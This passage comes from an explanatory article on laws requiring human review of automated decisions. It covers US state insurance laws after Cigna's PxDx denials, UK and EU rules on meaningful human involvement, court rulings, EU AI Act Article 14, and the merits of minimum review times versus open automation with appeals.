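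The word "individually" should rule out signing denials in batches of 50. The rest of the wording is less clear about what a hurried director must do when looking at one claim at a time. The law sets no minimum time and does not require the director to open the file, so a director who spends ten seconds on the codes and agrees with the software could say that they used their own judgement.

An earlier version of the bill would have banned insurers from using AI to deny claims. The Arizona Legislature dropped that ban, and the final text doesn't mention AI. Insurers can still use AI to recommend a denial, but they can't avoid the law by arguing that their software isn't AI. Cigna could have argued that under the earlier version, because it says PxDx is simple code matching and involves neither algorithms nor AI.

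Texas and Nebraska chose different wording in 2025. The Texas law bars the companies that review treatment for insurers from using automated systems to make a denial, even in part. The Nebraska law bars only denials based solely on AI, which leaves more room for nominal review because an insurer can point to the doctor's signature as a second basis. None of these four states sets a minimum review time per case.

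Many patients also fall outside state insurance laws. These laws generally don't apply when an employer pays its workers' medical bills from its own funds, even if it hires an insurer such as Cigna to process the claims.

### Meaningful involvement in UK law

UK data-protection law, by contrast, doesn't require a person to make most decisions, but it gives people more rights when no person was meaningfully involved. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules apply when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as refusing someone a loan or a job.

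An organisation that makes automated decisions about people has to tell them about the decisions and let them respond, contest the decisions and have a person review them. UK law now allows automated decisions using most kinds of data as long as these safeguards exist. The limits are much tighter for sensitive data, such as health information.

Review in name only can leave people worse off than openly automated decisions. If a company believes that its managers make the decisions, it won't tell rejected applicants that software rejected them, so they won't know they can ask for a person to review the decision.

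The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, has long held that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. In March 2026 it published draft guidance on automated decisions under the new Act. It also found a clear example of token involvement in recruitment, where hiring managers with many applications glanced at candidates the software had scored low, then rejected them.

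Suppose a manager has two hours to review 300 applications, or 24 seconds each. It makes sense to spend most of that time on the candidates with high scores, because one of them will probably get the job. If the manager spends three minutes on each of the top 30, the other 270 get less than 7 seconds each. A person has technically looked at every application, but for those 270 the score has effectively determined the outcome. The manager may still have been meaningfully involved in choosing among the top 30, so an organisation has to judge human involvement separately for each group.

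Spot checks don't solve this, because the test under the Act is whether a person was involved in taking the decision. If someone reads one rejected application in 20 before the rejection goes out, they may be meaningfully involved in that decision, but the other 19 are still solely automated. The sample is worth taking because it can show whether the scoring is faulty, but the employer should still give the other 19 applicants their rights.

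Under the ICO's audit toolkit, which organisations can use to check their own practices, reviewers should have a "manageable caseload". If a reviewer's coverage ratio is well below 1, their caseload isn't manageable. To show that its caseloads are manageable, an organisation would need to measure how long careful reviewers take, because a ratio based on the current pace would be near 1 no matter how rushed reviewers were.

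### Article 22 of the GDPR

The UK rules grew out of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is stricter. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

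Companies have often argued that Article 22 doesn't apply to them because an employee approves the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their part was much more than symbolic. The burden of proof mattered because only the company has the logs of how long anyone spent on a driver's file.

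Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a different arrangement involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay, and a bank used a score to decide on a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Under SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to answer for the result, because a bank employee was involved and the agency had made no final decision.

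The SCHUFA ruling may apply to many review queues. If a vendor's system scores job applicants and managers nearly always follow the score, the scoring itself may count as the decision. How often managers override the score then becomes legal evidence, but an employer would have a stronger case if it showed that managers catch errors planted to test them, rather than that they sometimes disagree with the score.

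In a third case, decided in 2025, a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a cheap contract because of a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. Without such an explanation, they would have little to say in an appeal.

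None of these rulings sets a minimum review time. To decide whether a review was symbolic, courts look at the reviewer's knowledge, authority and actual influence on the result. A short review time is only one sign that these were missing.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that screen job applicants, score people's credit or assess claims for public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which few laws mention by name.

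A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could well include enough time, but the Act doesn't specify a caseload or a minimum review time.

Article 14 contains one numerical rule. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. But two people could meet this requirement by spending a second each on a match, which would not improve the result much. In the US veterans' mail cases, claims went missing even though three people had to sign off.

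These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### Should the law set a minimum time?

A regulator can check a minimum time per case from a log, which is a large advantage over requiring review to be "meaningful" or "independent". The members suing Cigna filed their case in 2023 and won't get a trial before the end of 2027. If the law had required at least 30 seconds per case, an inspector with accurate records could have determined in an afternoon whether Cigna broke the rule.

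A minimum review time would also change how organisations plan. If every denial needs at least a minute of a doctor's time, an insurer that expects 300,000 denials has to budget for 5,000 hours before it switches the software on. A manager could not respond to a growing queue by telling reviewers to speed up, and a careful reviewer could point to the law when someone complained about their pace.

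A minimum review time would count idle seconds as review. A doctor could open ten claims in ten windows, wait a minute and deny them all, or software could hold each denial until the minute was up. The organisation would then have records showing adequate time for reviews that never happened, and these would be harder to challenge than a log that shows 1.2 seconds. The experiments with rare targets also showed that extra time doesn't reliably help even when people stay at the screen.

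A single minimum review time is also wrong for most cases. Suppose half of an insurer's mismatched claims contain a mistyped code that a doctor can recognise in 20 seconds, and the other half need 8 minutes with the patient's record. A one-minute minimum wastes 40 seconds on each easy claim and is 7 minutes too short for each hard one. The insurer can then argue that one minute was enough for the hard claims because it met the legal minimum. A regulator could set different minimums for different types of case, but it would have to revise them whenever the software or the mix of cases changed.

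Limits on volume avoid part of this problem. US law caps how many cervical slides one person may examine in a day, and a similar cap on denials would let a doctor spend 20 seconds on one claim and 8 minutes on another. But reviewers can also idle under a cap, and managers may treat it as a target.

A minimum time would probably work better as a presumption than as a safe harbour. If a reviewer was faster than the threshold, the law would assume that no review had taken place unless the organisation could show otherwise, perhaps because the reviewer had already read the case as part of a group. The organisation would still have to show that slower reviewers had opened the right records and could disagree. The threshold could then be low, since it would only need to catch cases where nobody could have read the item. Cigna would have had to justify its 1.2-second decisions under almost any threshold.

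The minimum review time should also apply only to decisions that can hurt someone. Arizona and California require a professional for denials but let insurers approve claims automatically. A minimum time for approving claims would delay payments to doctors and patients while protecting few people.

### Automating openly, with a right of appeal

An organisation could also stop presenting fast approvals as human review, let the software decide, tell people so, and have its reviewers handle objections. The California and Arizona laws prohibit this for denials based on medical necessity. UK law permits it for many other decisions, and EU law permits it within the exceptions in Article 22.

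The case for removing human sign-off is strongest when the review is nominal. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds prevents hardly any errors, and patients may take the signature to mean that a professional has considered their case. Removing it loses little and gives people a more accurate idea of how the decision was made.

How much the results of fast denials differ from those of real review depends on how many people appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. In their complaint, the members put the appeal rate at about 0.2% of denied claims, but that figure comes from insurance sold on public marketplaces and isn't specific to PxDx. Citing a congressional letter, ProPublica reported that people appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval in Cigna's private Medicare plans, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded.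 People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% doesn't mean that most denials were wrong.

Suppose that 30,000 of 300,000 denials are wrong. Doctors who spent 3 minutes on each denial and caught 90% of the errors would prevent 27,000 wrong denials in 15,000 hours. Now suppose that the insurer automates the denials and 5% of all patients appeal, including 20% of those with a wrong denial. A thorough half-hour review of each of the 15,000 appeals would take 7,500 hours. Even if every justified appeal succeeded, the reviews would correct only 6,000 errors. The insurer would spend half as many hours on review, but 24,000 patients would still have a bill they shouldn't have to pay.

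A better appeals process could narrow the gap. Van Terheyden needed two appeals, seven months and his own medical training to recover $350, and most people would have given up. An insurer could let patients appeal from the denial notice with one click, send the case to someone who reads the file, and suspend the bill during the appeal. If reviewers keep overturning denials for one combination of test and diagnosis, the insurer could also correct the list and pay everyone it refused for that reason, including those who never appealed.

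Appeals work best when people can recognise a mistake while there is still time to fix it. A patient with an unexpected bill can do this. A patient whose insurer refuses urgent treatment may recognise the mistake but can't wait for an appeal. A rejected job applicant often can't tell a faulty score from strong competition, and someone else may have the job before anyone reviews the application again. An employer that automates these rejections should therefore have someone read a random sample of low-scored applications in full before it makes an offer, to catch faulty scores even if nobody appeals.
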